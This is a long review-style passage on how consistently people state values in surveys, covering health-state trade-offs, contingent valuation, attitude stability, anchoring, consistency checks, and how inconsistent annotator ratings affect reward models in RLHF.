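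The count shows that people don't generally ignore quantity. But a study passes this test if it detects any increase, however small. In one large survey that Baron cites, people who named their own figure offered 57% more for 57 wilderness areas than for one, and people who accepted or rejected a set price were willing to pay only 34% more. A study with a large enough sample could pass the test with increases of that size, but an analyst would still struggle to put a value on 20 areas. Economists don't expect people to pay 57 times as much, because incomes are limited and each further area may matter less. But they haven't agreed on how much more would be enough, which is partly why the dispute has lasted, with Hausman still calling the method "hopeless" in 2012.

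Both sides accept that small risks are a problem for these surveys. In a study in the United States and Canada, researchers showed people grids of 1,000 squares, with red squares for deaths, and asked what they would pay to lower their own risk by 1 or 5 in 1,000. In a practice question, about 12% picked the wrong grid as the more dangerous one. Even after the researchers removed people who misunderstood the risks, the average payment was not proportional to the risk reduction. It was much closer to proportional among respondents who said they were confident in their answers.

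None of these tests measures stability. A person who ignores quantity might name the same sum every year.

### Political and moral attitudes

Political scientists have the best evidence on stability over long periods. In *Plus ça change*, Converse and Gregory Markus (1979) followed up Converse's early work with a panel of Americans interviewed between 1972 and 1976. People's positions on moral issues such as abortion and marijuana were more stable than their positions on economic policy and especially foreign policy. Party loyalty was more stable still. The study measured stability as the correlation between answers people gave years apart, so its results can't be compared with the percentages from the health surveys.

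Answers on moral issues may be more stable because people can form a view on abortion without following the news, whereas a view on military aid requires some knowledge of the countries involved. Another possible reason is that people tend to discuss moral issues, and churches and parties tend to take clear positions on them. The difference in stability does not show which of these reasons matters.

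A correlation between two interviews also can't distinguish a person who has changed their mind from one who answers erratically. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separated the two for 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They compared two models. In the first, people start from their previous answer and update it:

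answer now = previous answer + new influences

In the second, they have a settled view, and each answer departs from it temporarily:

answer now = settled view + temporary influences

Suppose someone rates their agreement with a statement at 2 in one interview and 4 in the next. The best guess for a third interview is 4 if their view has changed, but closer to 3, the average of the two, if their view is settled.

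The settled model fitted better overall. Most of the changes between 2006 and 2014 were short-lived or came from measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. They were also more common for public behaviour, such as attending church or belonging to a party, than for private attitudes, such as calling oneself liberal or conservative. People also reported their public behaviour more consistently than their private attitudes.

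People with a settled view can still answer inconsistently. Some questions got nearly random responses, although people were consistent on several policy questions that receive little publicity. In *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, a dissertation covering 544 questions from ten panels, Kiley (2021) found that attitudes were stable on average over the long term but often very unstable in the short term. Still, every issue had some people who gave stable answers, as Converse's model would predict.

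Adults sometimes change permanently. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panel studies that attitudes shift after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have reached opposite conclusions because they asked whether people change rather than how much.

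The most useful figure for shorter intervals comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 Americans answered questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, and matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 75% for health states. Many of the survey's questions offer more than two answers, which makes people less likely to match by chance, but it also includes questions about people's lives and habits, which should be easier to answer the same way twice.

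### Abstract values

Questionnaires about general values ask people to rate broad statements rather than decide a particular case. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Mapping the Moral Domain*, Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) gave it to 123 students twice, an average of just over five weeks apart. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. Retests of the questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's circle of ten values have generally given broadly similar correlations.

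These figures are respectable, but part of the stability comes from averaging. Each moral foundation score combines six questions, and a careless answer to one of them has little effect on the total. Psychologists estimate the benefit with the Spearman-Brown formula. If each question has a reliability of *r*, and *k* equally good questions measure the same thing, the reliability of their average is:

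*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Averaging six questions that each have a reliability of only 0.30 gives a score with a reliability of 1.8 / 2.5, or 0.72. A questionnaire can therefore seem stable even if people answer each question quite erratically. A fair comparison between abstract values and kidney dilemmas would have to use single questions for both or averages for both.

Abstract questions may also be easier because a respondent can rate both fairness and loyalty as very important without saying which should give way.

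### Related questions on the same topic

We might expect someone with a firm view on euthanasia to give similar answers when asked whether it is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested the consistency of 165 people as a comparison for language models. 84 people answered several related questions about one controversial American topic, and the other 81 answered rewordings of the same question.

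The researchers coded each answer as supporting or opposing the topic and measured how much a person's answers differed. A score of 0 means the person always took the same side, and the maximum, about 0.46, means their answers were evenly split. Scores for related questions averaged 0.29 across topics and ranged from 0 to 0.44. People were very consistent on women's rights and income inequality but inconsistent on euthanasia and religious freedom.

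The average score is closer than it looks to what guessing would produce. By a rough calculation, someone who answered four or five questions by tossing a coin would score between 0.34 and 0.40. But mixed answers are not necessarily guesses, because, as Moore and colleagues point out, a person may oppose euthanasia morally and still think it should be legal. The scores for individual topics are also very imprecise, because 84 people across 28 topics is only about three per topic. The study is therefore better evidence that consistency varies between topics than that any particular topic is especially consistent or inconsistent.

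### The domains compared

The third column of the table shows why the results don't form a ranking:

| Domain | Method | What the figure measures | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health states | Same pair repeated within one survey | Stability within people | Same choice 73% to 78% of the time | Some close calls, some careless answers |
| Health states | Scores fitted to pairwise comparisons | Agreement between countries' averages | Correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 in Europe | Errors cancel out, and conditions range from trivial to severe |
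| Illness against death | Choice between two health programmes | Sensitivity to quantity | 12 to 19 points more support when the number rises from 1,500 to 10,000 | People struggle to use the numbers |
| Wilderness areas | Contingent valuation | Sensitivity to quantity | 34% to 57% more money for 57 areas than for one | People judge the importance of the cause |
| Moral and political issues | Interviews years apart | Stability within people | Moral issues more stable than economic or foreign policy | Less need for information, more public discussion |
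| Attitudes and habits | Same survey after two weeks | Stability within people | About 81% of answers match | Mixes easy and difficult questions |
| Moral foundations | Same questionnaire after five weeks | Stability of people's positions relative to one another | Correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 | Each score averages six answers |
| Controversial US topics | Related questions in one survey | Coherence within people | 0 to 0.44, where 0.46 is the maximum | Related questions can raise different considerations |

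### Four possible explanations

**Familiarity.** People can be expected to answer more consistently about things they know. The OECD guide says that contingent valuation works better for familiar goods, and cites a survey in which visitors to London's Natural History Museum valued entry at just under £7, in line with what museums charge for special exhibitions. Converse also found that people gave more stable answers on topics they had raised themselves. But people can be consistent about unfamiliar choices too. Few people have ever allocated a kidney, yet participants were 99% stable on easy kidney comparisons. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee consistency, since most adults are familiar with cars, but respondents offered only 20% more for three times the safety.

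**Concrete quantities.** Exact numbers seem to improve answers only when respondents can see what the numbers mean. In the questions about health programmes and wilderness areas, the numbers were explicit, but people largely ignored them. Baron reports that people became more sensitive to quantity when they compared two public expenditures instead of valuing one alone, which fits Hsee's evaluability hypothesis. Confident respondents who saw risks as coloured squares also gave answers more nearly proportional to the numbers. Designers therefore have reason to give respondents something to compare a number with.

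**One dominant consideration.** If one reason outweighs all the others, small changes in attention or mood should not change a person's answer. This explanation has the most direct support, since the size of the gap between two options predicted how stable answers were in the kidney studies. It could also explain why topics within a domain differ so much. Many people may see women's rights as a matter of equality alone, while euthanasia raises questions about suffering, consent and the role of doctors. That is a guess, because Moore and colleagues did not measure these considerations. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to estimate the weight of each consideration from other questions, as Keswani and colleagues did for kidneys.

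**Social consensus.** When nearly everyone keeps giving the same answer, few individuals can be changing theirs, but people can also be consistent on questions that divide them. Americans disagree about abortion and about which party to support, yet their answers on both are among the most stable in panel studies. Groups can also agree when their members answer inconsistently. In the Dutch health survey, scores from people of different ages, sexes and levels of education correlated above 0.95, though individuals repeated only about 74% of their choices. Moore and colleagues found that chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, but the study gave people only controversial ones, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of them.

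The four explanations can also overlap. People have often already decided what matters most on a familiar issue, and public debate may have helped them decide. Separating these influences would take an experiment that varied one at a time, for example by giving some respondents a week to learn about an unfamiliar issue before asking about it twice.

### Missing comparisons

Health surveys have very large samples, but they repeated questions only minutes apart, so they can't show whether a judgment about two illnesses would last a week. The people who compared fatal and non-fatal illnesses did not answer the same question twice, so it is unclear whether those who ignored the numbers were guessing or following a stable rule, such as always preventing deaths.

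The main tests of contingent valuation also can't show whether a person would give the same answer again, because they compare different groups who each answer once. Political panels follow the same people for years but seldom ask how much of one good someone would give up for another, so they can't test sensitivity to quantity. Value questionnaires usually don't ask for trade-offs. It is especially hard to tell whether refusals to trade are consistent, since researchers have seldom checked whether people repeat them on another day.

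To compare domains fairly, researchers would need to ask one group of people questions from every domain, each with two possible answers, and repeat them after the same interval. They would also need to make the choices about equally hard in each domain. Otherwise the answers in one domain could look more consistent only because its questions were easier.

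## Detecting and reducing errors

Suppose an investigator has worked out from someone's kidney choices that one dependent is worth five years of life. Before using that rate, the investigator needs to know whether the person would give it again, and whether it came from the person's values or from some feature of the survey. Six checks can help: repeating a question, rewording it, swapping the order, varying a quantity, looking for circular preferences, and measuring the same exchange rate in two ways. Each check misses some errors, and the right remedy depends on what caused the failure.

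### Repeating, rewording and swapping

Repeating a question shows how much a person's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. Waiting a few days and shuffling the layout make it harder for people to repeat an answer from memory. But repetition doesn't detect mistakes that a person makes every time.

Investigators detect wording effects by asking the question again in different words that mean the same thing, and order effects by swapping the two options or moving the question to another part of the survey. Some answers will change anyway, so both checks need a control in which the question is repeated unchanged. For example, someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time changes about 24% of their answers between any two occasions. If 30% change after a rewording, the wording probably accounts for only about six percentage points. Position hardly mattered in the European health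 survey, where reversing a pair lowered the share of repeated choices by only two points.

The direction of the changes also helps show their cause. Answers change in both directions when people are wavering, but mostly in one direction when a wording is loaded. Comparing the two versions won't reveal any bias they share, for example if both mention a patient's drinking first.

### Quantities that should and should not matter

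Investigators can also change a quantity that ought to affect the answer. In the car-safety survey, a larger reduction in risk barely raised payments. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) shows why such answers are hard to generalise. If a reduction of 4 in 100,000 is worth $100 and a reduction of 12 in 100,000 is worth $120, a straight line through the two points implies that people would pay $90 for no reduction at all. An analyst could instead assume that cutting the reduction to a third always cuts the payment to five-sixths. A reduction of 0.44 in 100,000 would then be worth about $69, or $156 for each 1 in 100,000, and this rate would rise without limit as the reduction shrank. An ordinary margin of error would not show how wrong such an estimate might be.

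Changing a quantity that should not matter is just as useful. Baron asked 53 people about shopping trips for electronics. On average, they would pay about $16 to cut an hour from a trip to buy a $90 CD player, but about $29 to cut an hour from a trip to buy a $270 television. They seem to have judged the extra cost as a proportion of the price. A survey that used only the CD player would have produced a single value for an hour and would not have revealed the inconsistency.

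Neither version of this check detects errors in the overall level of the answers. If someone states twice what they would really pay for everything, their answers will still change with quantity in the right proportions.

### Circles and second routes

If someone chooses A over B and B over C, they should choose A over C. If they choose C over A instead, their answers form a circle. One set of three is a weak test, because only two of the eight possible combinations of answers form a circle, so someone who guesses at random will pass three times in four. People with settled priorities will also fail occasionally. Someone who ranks three patients as A, B, C but gives their usual answer only 86% of the time on each pair will produce a circle about 12% of the time. Investigators therefore need many sets of three, and should compare the number of circles with the number that ordinary wavering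 would produce.

A more demanding check measures the same exchange rate by two routes. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, asked 20 people, most of them students, how many times worse one condition was than another. On average, their answers implied that blindness in one eye was 0.138 times as bad as blindness in both, and that blindness in both eyes was 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying the two gives a value for blindness in one eye relative to being blind and deaf:

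0.138 × 0.174 = 0.024

When people compared those two conditions directly, the result was 0.106, more than four times as large. A health planner could therefore make treatment for one eye look four times as valuable by choosing the other method.

Earlier researchers had found the same problem in person trade-offs and suggested that people were trying to be fair to patients with different conditions. But here it also appeared when people only compared conditions, with no treatment to share out. Baron and colleagues think it more likely that people start from one condition and adjust too little for how the other differs.

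In another pair of questions, most participants' ratings contradicted their comparisons. Nineteen of the 20 participants said that it was worse for a blind person to become deaf as well than for a healthy person to become blind. On a scale from 0 for no impairment to 100 for being blind and deaf, that answer implies a score below 50 for blindness. Yet 19 of the 20 then scored it at 50 or more, and 16 at 60 or more, although the instructions told them to make the scale match their comparisons.

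Few people pass the numerical version of this test. *The person trade off method and the transitivity principle* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2003) used person trade-offs to study how the public prioritises patients of different ages, and found that very few answers could be predicted from two others. The numbers agreed on average once the study excluded people whose answers did not even form a consistent ranking. Checking rankings is a simple way to find some of the least reliable answers. But excluding people changes whose values the survey represents, so investigators should report the results with and without them.

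### Consistent mistakes

Someone who misreads a question in the same way every time can pass most of these checks. If a respondent thinks that "seven years on the waiting list" means the patient has seven more years to wait, repeating the question or swapping the patients will not reveal the mistake. Their preferences won't be circular, and their answers will change consistently with the number of years. Rewording may catch the mistake, but only if the new version replaces the phrase they misunderstood.

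People can also distort numbers consistently. Suppose a respondent thinks condition A is four times as bad as B, and B nine times as bad as C, but always reports the square root of the ratio. They report 2 and 3 for these comparisons, and 6 for A against C, where the true ratio is 36. The direct answer of 6 equals the product of the other two answers, even though it is too small by a factor of six.

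To catch mistakes like these, investigators have to look at what the answers imply. Baron and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings implied that a harmless, pea-sized cyst on the hand was 8% as bad as death. Repeating the questions would not have revealed the problem, but asking a few respondents whether they would accept a one-in-twelve risk of death to remove the cyst probably would have. Investigators can also ask people to explain a question in their own words before answering it.

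### When repetition helps

If a person's answers vary at random, investigators can ask the same question three times and take the majority. Let *p* be the chance that the person gives their usual answer, and suppose that one answer does not affect the next. The majority matches the usual answer if all three answers do, or if exactly two do:

P(majority is the usual answer) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

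| Chance of the usual answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 95% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% |

Repeating a question works well for people who already answer fairly consistently. If someone gives their preferred answer only 55% of the time, it would take roughly 270 answers for the majority to match that preference with 95% probability. In that case, it makes more sense to record a close call or let the person say they are undecided. Repetition also helps less if people remember their earlier answers. If everyone copies their first answer, three answers are no more informative than one.

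Repeating a question does not reduce bias, and taking the majority answer can make the result worse. Suppose loaded wording leads someone to give the wrong answer, one they would reject on reflection, 86% of the time. If they are asked three times, the majority answer will be wrong 95% of the time. The investigator may trust this answer more because it looks very stable.

### Letting people reconsider

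When two of a person's answers conflict, investigators can ask the person to reconsider them. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,313 people rated cases on a six-point scale. The cases included five pairs that the researchers considered morally equivalent, but people rated the two cases in a pair differently 62% of the time. Everyone then rated the cases again. One group saw them separately, as before, and a second group saw each pair side by side. A third group also saw the pairs side by side, but first looked at their earlier ratings and said whether these were consistent.

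| Second round | Average reduction in inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 23% | 38% |
| Cases shown side by side | 38% | 52% |
| Side by side, after a question about consistency | 48% | 51% |

Seeing the pairs side by side helped a little more than seeing them separately (d = 0.27). The extra question about consistency had no clear benefit. The ten-point difference in the middle column was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and the question did not increase the share of pairs that became fully consistent.

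The whole sample's average inconsistency fell from 5.2 to 3.2 on a scale that runs to 25. Random wavering can't easily explain this improvement, because it would have left the average about the same. But the experiment does not show that the second ratings were better. A person who rated one case in a pair 2 and the other 5 could become consistent by changing either rating, and both changes would lower the inconsistency score equally. Some people who saw the pairs side by side may also have guessed that the researchers wanted matching ratings.

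Many conflicts remained. People left 30% of the inconsistent pairs unchanged and increased the inconsistency in another 7%. Those who admitted being inconsistent corrected themselves more often, but some of them changed nothing, and some people who didn't admit it became consistent anyway. A few people may have seen a moral difference that the researchers had missed.

Baron recommends pointing out the conflict and asking the respondent to resolve it. Analysts who advise companies and governments on decisions already work this way. In their experience, people usually feel surer of some answers than of others, so they can change the doubtful ones without giving up anything they strongly believe. In the health experiments by Baron and colleagues, practice at making answers consistent within one method carried over to another and brought answers from rating scales and person trade-offs closer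 together. This closer agreement is better evidence than consistency within one method, because two methods can each be consistent and still disagree. Participants raised no serious objections to the procedure.

Investigators should still let people refuse to revise inconsistent answers. Suppose someone answers a person trade-off by saying that curing 10 people of condition A is as good as curing 30 of a milder condition B, and that curing 10 of B is as good as curing 30 of a still milder condition C. Multiplying these answers implies that curing 10 of A is as good as curing 90 of C, but when asked to compare A and C directly, the person again says 30. They may have adjusted too little, or they may always give sicker patients the same priority, however much sicker they are. In the second case, they reject the multiplication's assumption that only the severity of the conditions matters, and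 forcing them to write 90 would make the data more consistent but misreport their view.

People can also correct what a model infers from their choices. In the experiment on everyday dilemmas, participants deleted or adjusted the model's inferences, and these corrections made its predictions more accurate. The size of the gain depended on how much weight the corrections were given. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the weight they used during the experiment was too large, and afterwards chose a smaller one by testing it on other participants. The best weight also differed between dilemmas and films, so a designer who wants to use this kind of feedback needs a small pilot study to set it.

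### Making the question easier

Sometimes people answer inconsistently because the question is too hard. For example, preference reversals between gambles arise largely because people misjudge a gamble when they have to name its price. A choice list instead gives them a series of easy choices. Each row offers either the gamble or a guaranteed amount of money, which rises from row to row. The row where a person switches from the gamble to the guaranteed amount shows roughly what the gamble is worth to them.

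Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, tested choice lists on 248 students of medicine or economics. The students advised imaginary clients on investments and an imaginary terminally ill patient on treatments. They chose between a safer and a riskier gamble and valued each one, answering these three questions in random order. To value the gambles, they named a figure themselves in half of the tasks and used a choice list in the other half, with software that prevented them from switching back and forth. Reversals fell from 57.5% with open questions to 44.4% with lists.

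The choice lists probably caused only part of this drop. Nearly all reversals came from students who chose the safer gamble but put a higher value on the riskier one. Students chose the safer gamble 89% of the time in the open-question tasks and 78% of the time in the choice-list tasks, so fewer students in the choice-list tasks could make this kind of reversal. The choice between the gambles had the same format in both, so a list could have influenced it only if the student had filled it in first. Among students who chose the safer gamble, the reversal rate fell from 64% to 55%, a drop of nine points compared with thirteen overall.

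Economics students reversed less often with lists when advising the patient (43% against 59%), but for medical students the difference was small and not statistically significant (55% against 60%). The economist Adam Oliver had earlier tried to help people by offering them a selection of amounts, but this made no notable difference. Neumann-Böhme and colleagues add that fewer reversals need not mean more accurate preferences, since people may see what the list is for and try to look consistent.

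#### Breaking a value into parts

Another approach is to divide a complicated judgment into simpler ones. For public goods such as a clean lake, Gregory and colleagues proposed a procedure with four steps:

1. The analyst meets between three and ten groups of affected people, such as environmentalists and local businesses, and lists everything about the lake that matters to them. Each item needs a measure, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
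2. The groups score the possible levels of each measure from 0 to 100, then say how important each range is compared with the others. The analyst checks these weights by a second route. If going from 0 to 100 on scale A is twice as good as on scale B, and B is four times as good as C, then A should be eight times as good as C.
3. The analyst adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into dollars, using an item whose price is known, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery.
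4. The analyst changes the scores and weights to see which ones affect the total most, then returns to the groups to discuss those.

Dividing the question this way should keep people from overlooking things that matter to them, and they don't have to put a price on the whole lake. The procedure involves fewer than 100 people because each has to answer so many questions. Gregory and colleagues proposed it but did not test whether it gives better answers than an ordinary survey.

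A known weakness of the second step is that people often give a range the same weight however wide it is. In an experiment Baron describes, people weighing holidays against salary in a job gave holidays no more weight when the difference was between 5 and 25 days than when it was between 10 and 20. They did better when they had to compare the ranges directly, for instance by saying that the holiday range was worth a fifth of the salary range. In another study, Baron and Joshua Greene reduced the problem further by letting people supply both amounts. People named a tax and a percentage cut in land purchases for national parks that would be equally important, instead of saying what tax they would pay to prevent a 10% cut.

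### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

People's answers can pass nearly every check described so far even when they started from an arbitrary number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, so they agreed about which product was better despite having little idea what either was worth to them.

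In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise. One group said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third saw no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise, three times for each length. After each answer, they also indicated whether they would accept five cents less or five cents more. If their replies conflicted, the software displayed an instruction to reconsider.

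The answers were good by most standards, with the average price rising from 28 cents to 49 and then 66 as the noise got longer. But people who had first seen 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first seen 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not shrink detectably over the nine trials, and auctions in a further experiment did not remove it either. A check for circular preferences would not have revealed the problem, because anyone who remembers their earlier answers can stay consistent with them. The researchers could detect the effect only because they had given different people different starting figures.

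The same thing can happen without money. When 59 people chose between an unpleasant drink and the noise, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. The first number people consider could also influence how they trade off years of life against dependents.

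Gregory and colleagues report an even larger gap for deaths. One group rated how serious deaths from 34 causes were for society compared with a loss of $1 million, and another group compared them with a loss of $10,000. On average, both groups rated a death caused by alcohol about 0.9 times as serious as the loss they were given, and their ratings of the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94. An analyst would conclude from the first group that such a death costs society about $910,000 and from the second that it costs about $8,900. The procedure for valuing a lake could have the same problem, because a single arbitrary conversion into dollars would affect every figure, so Gregory and colleagues advise making the conversion at several points.

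Later research suggests that starting figures usually matter less than they did in these experiments. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results on judgments of all kinds, reports a large average effect (g = 0.83, on a scale similar to Cohen's d). The effect was smaller or absent when the figure was random, when people had a financial incentive, or when researchers had tried to counteract it. For prices, *Anchoring in economics* (Maniadis) reports a moderate effect across 53 studies. This effect was smaller than in the early studies and larger when the figure was not random. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, dispute one reported failure to replicate the work of Ariely and colleagues, arguing that its results were entirely consistent with the original.

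This is only partly reassuring for surveys, because people may ignore a number they know is random, but a figure printed in a questionnaire looks like a hint about what a reasonable answer would be. Designers should leave out such figures where possible and otherwise vary them between respondents. If respondents shown different figures give different amounts but similar rankings, the survey supports a claim only about the ranking.

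### Evidence beyond consistency

An investigator can also test estimated values by using them to predict new choices. These should differ from the choices used to estimate the values, because an accidental starting figure affects all the prices in a session and makes them easy to predict from one another. Ariely and colleagues found that the effect of such figures did not carry over to different comparisons. In one experiment, people who had started from 90 cents asked for 73 cents to hear the first noise, while people who had started from 10 cents asked for 34. But when both groups chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise, similar shares picked the noise (64% and 72%). The experiment had only 44 participants and could have missed a moderate difference, but anyone predicting that choice from the prices would have expected a large one. For kidney allocation, an investigator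 could estimate weights from pairwise comparisons and, a week later, test how well they predict choices from short lists of candidates.

Investigators can also show a person the estimated rate, along with some decisions that follow from it, and ask whether they accept it on reflection. Someone who learns that their answers make one dependent worth five years might say that this is right for young children but not for adults. A person's endorsement is not enough by itself either, because participants in the film experiment preferred corrected profiles that predicted their choices no better than the originals.

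The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. A penalty for overweight patients may predict someone's choices well, yet the person may reject it when they see it written down. An investigator should keep the penalty if the goal is to forecast the person's choices. If the goal is a rule the person would stand behind, the investigator should treat the rejection as a reason to remove the penalty, then check whether the person accepts the resulting decisions.

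The table matches common symptoms with tests and remedies:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers change in both directions when repeated | Random error or a close call | Repeat the question several times, days apart | Take the majority, or record a close call |
| Answers move one way after rewording or reordering | Framing or order effect | Compare with plain repetition | Use balanced wording and show equivalent cases side by side |
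| Amounts barely respond to quantity | Judging the type of good, not how much of it | Vary the quantity | Have people compare ranges or supply both amounts |
| Choices and stated values disagree | Naming a value is too hard | Use both formats | Use a guided choice list |
| Two routes give different exchange rates | Too little adjustment, or a principle of fairness | Multiply two ratios and compare with the third | Show the conflict and let the person revise or explain |
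| Orderly answers differ between groups | Arbitrary starting figure | Vary the figure at random | Remove the figure, or report only the ranking |
| Consistent answers have absurd implications | Misreading | Ask the person to explain the question | Clarify it and ask again |

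## Using elicited values to train AI systems

Chatbot developers rarely check answers this closely. They collect many quick judgments, seldom ask the same person about the same output twice, and train a system on the results.

### From a rating to a training target

In RLHF, paid workers called annotators first compare or rate a language model's outputs for the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a program that gives any output a single score, to predict those judgments. If the judgments are comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula for this training. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

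The last stage can turn a narrow majority into near-uniform behaviour. If 55% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the gap in reward between them equals the log-odds, ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Developers normally penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. In theory, with a penalty of strength *β*, training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/*β*). If *β* were 0.05, a value invented for this example, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give A about 98% of the time after training, and users could not tell from its answers that annotators were almost evenly split.

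The effect of unstable answers depends on whether they lean in one direction. Suppose half of the annotators hold a view and pick A 90% of the time, while the other half have no view. If the second group guesses at random, A wins 70% of the comparisons. The reward gap between A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. If the second group always picks the longer answer, and B is longer, A wins 45% of the comparisons and the system learns to give B. Collecting more judgments would not correct this bias.

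### Whether the ratings are preferences

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out which answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot responses out of 100. In PluriHarms, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

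The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

These rates are hard to interpret. The researchers chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If such shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, whatever their typical size. The PluriHarms figure also comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by many people. In four of the seven, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, so a 15-point gap could be correct.

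The three pairs they judged equivalent, which give a better estimate, had differences of more than 15 points in 29% of cases and more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But the second prompt referred to maximising power output, which may sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know how reactors work. The annotator may have misunderstood the danger rather than lacked a view about it.

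#### Four types of answer

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the same person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. The researchers sorted these cases into four types, each with its own remedy:

| Type | Meaning | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
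| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment from whatever stands out | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task failed, for example because the annotator misread it | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | 1 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

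One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The table does not show how common each type is in PRISM, because the researchers classified only cases that were already inconsistent. They also used the content of the prompt to separate the first two types, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from how they defined the types. Some of the changes may have been reasonable. PRISM participants scored up to four responses to the same prompt, so a plain greeting could deserve a lower score when the other responses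 were better.

Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators understand the task, because each annotator can apply their own interpretation consistently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, combining their ratings produces a score that measures neither quality.

#### What happens when inconsistent people are removed

Most importantly, excluding inconsistent annotators can change the group's verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

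This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. The filter may therefore have removed people with moderate views as well as people with no views. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6% is not due to inconsistency alone. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering improves a trained reward model.

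Developers could not easily replace the filter by screening annotators for demographics, politics or psychological traits, because these explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. Inattention does not seem to fully explain the inconsistencies either, since they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

#### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

One reply is that existing methods are enough. Developers can extend the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each annotator, so that a person who guesses has little influence on the scores, or with terms for the length and position of each answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, and that training on a weak preference can be defensible when someone picks A in, say, 75% of contexts. But they argue that a single noise model does not clearly distinguish an answer that is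 uninformative about values from one that depends on the wording. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms was skewed towards lower harm ratings, and that ordinary noise models handle such skew badly.

The reply is right about the mathematics, but the data usually aren't good enough to support it. An annotator who guesses and one who firmly holds unusual values will both disagree with the predictions of a model fitted to everyone's answers. Repeating some questions would separate them, because only the second will give the same answers again. The researchers suggest that repeating even a few questions could help, so cost is not a strong reason to avoid doing it.

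### Stated priorities and rewarded responses

Developers could instead ask people what they want from a chatbot. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well such statements match people's ratings of chatbot responses, using data from 1,396 PRISM participants. The participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before talking to any chatbot, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models.

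Among responses to the same prompt, length, which the survey did not cover, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.6 more points out of 100. Responses with lists or headings also tended to score higher, and refusals tended to score lower.

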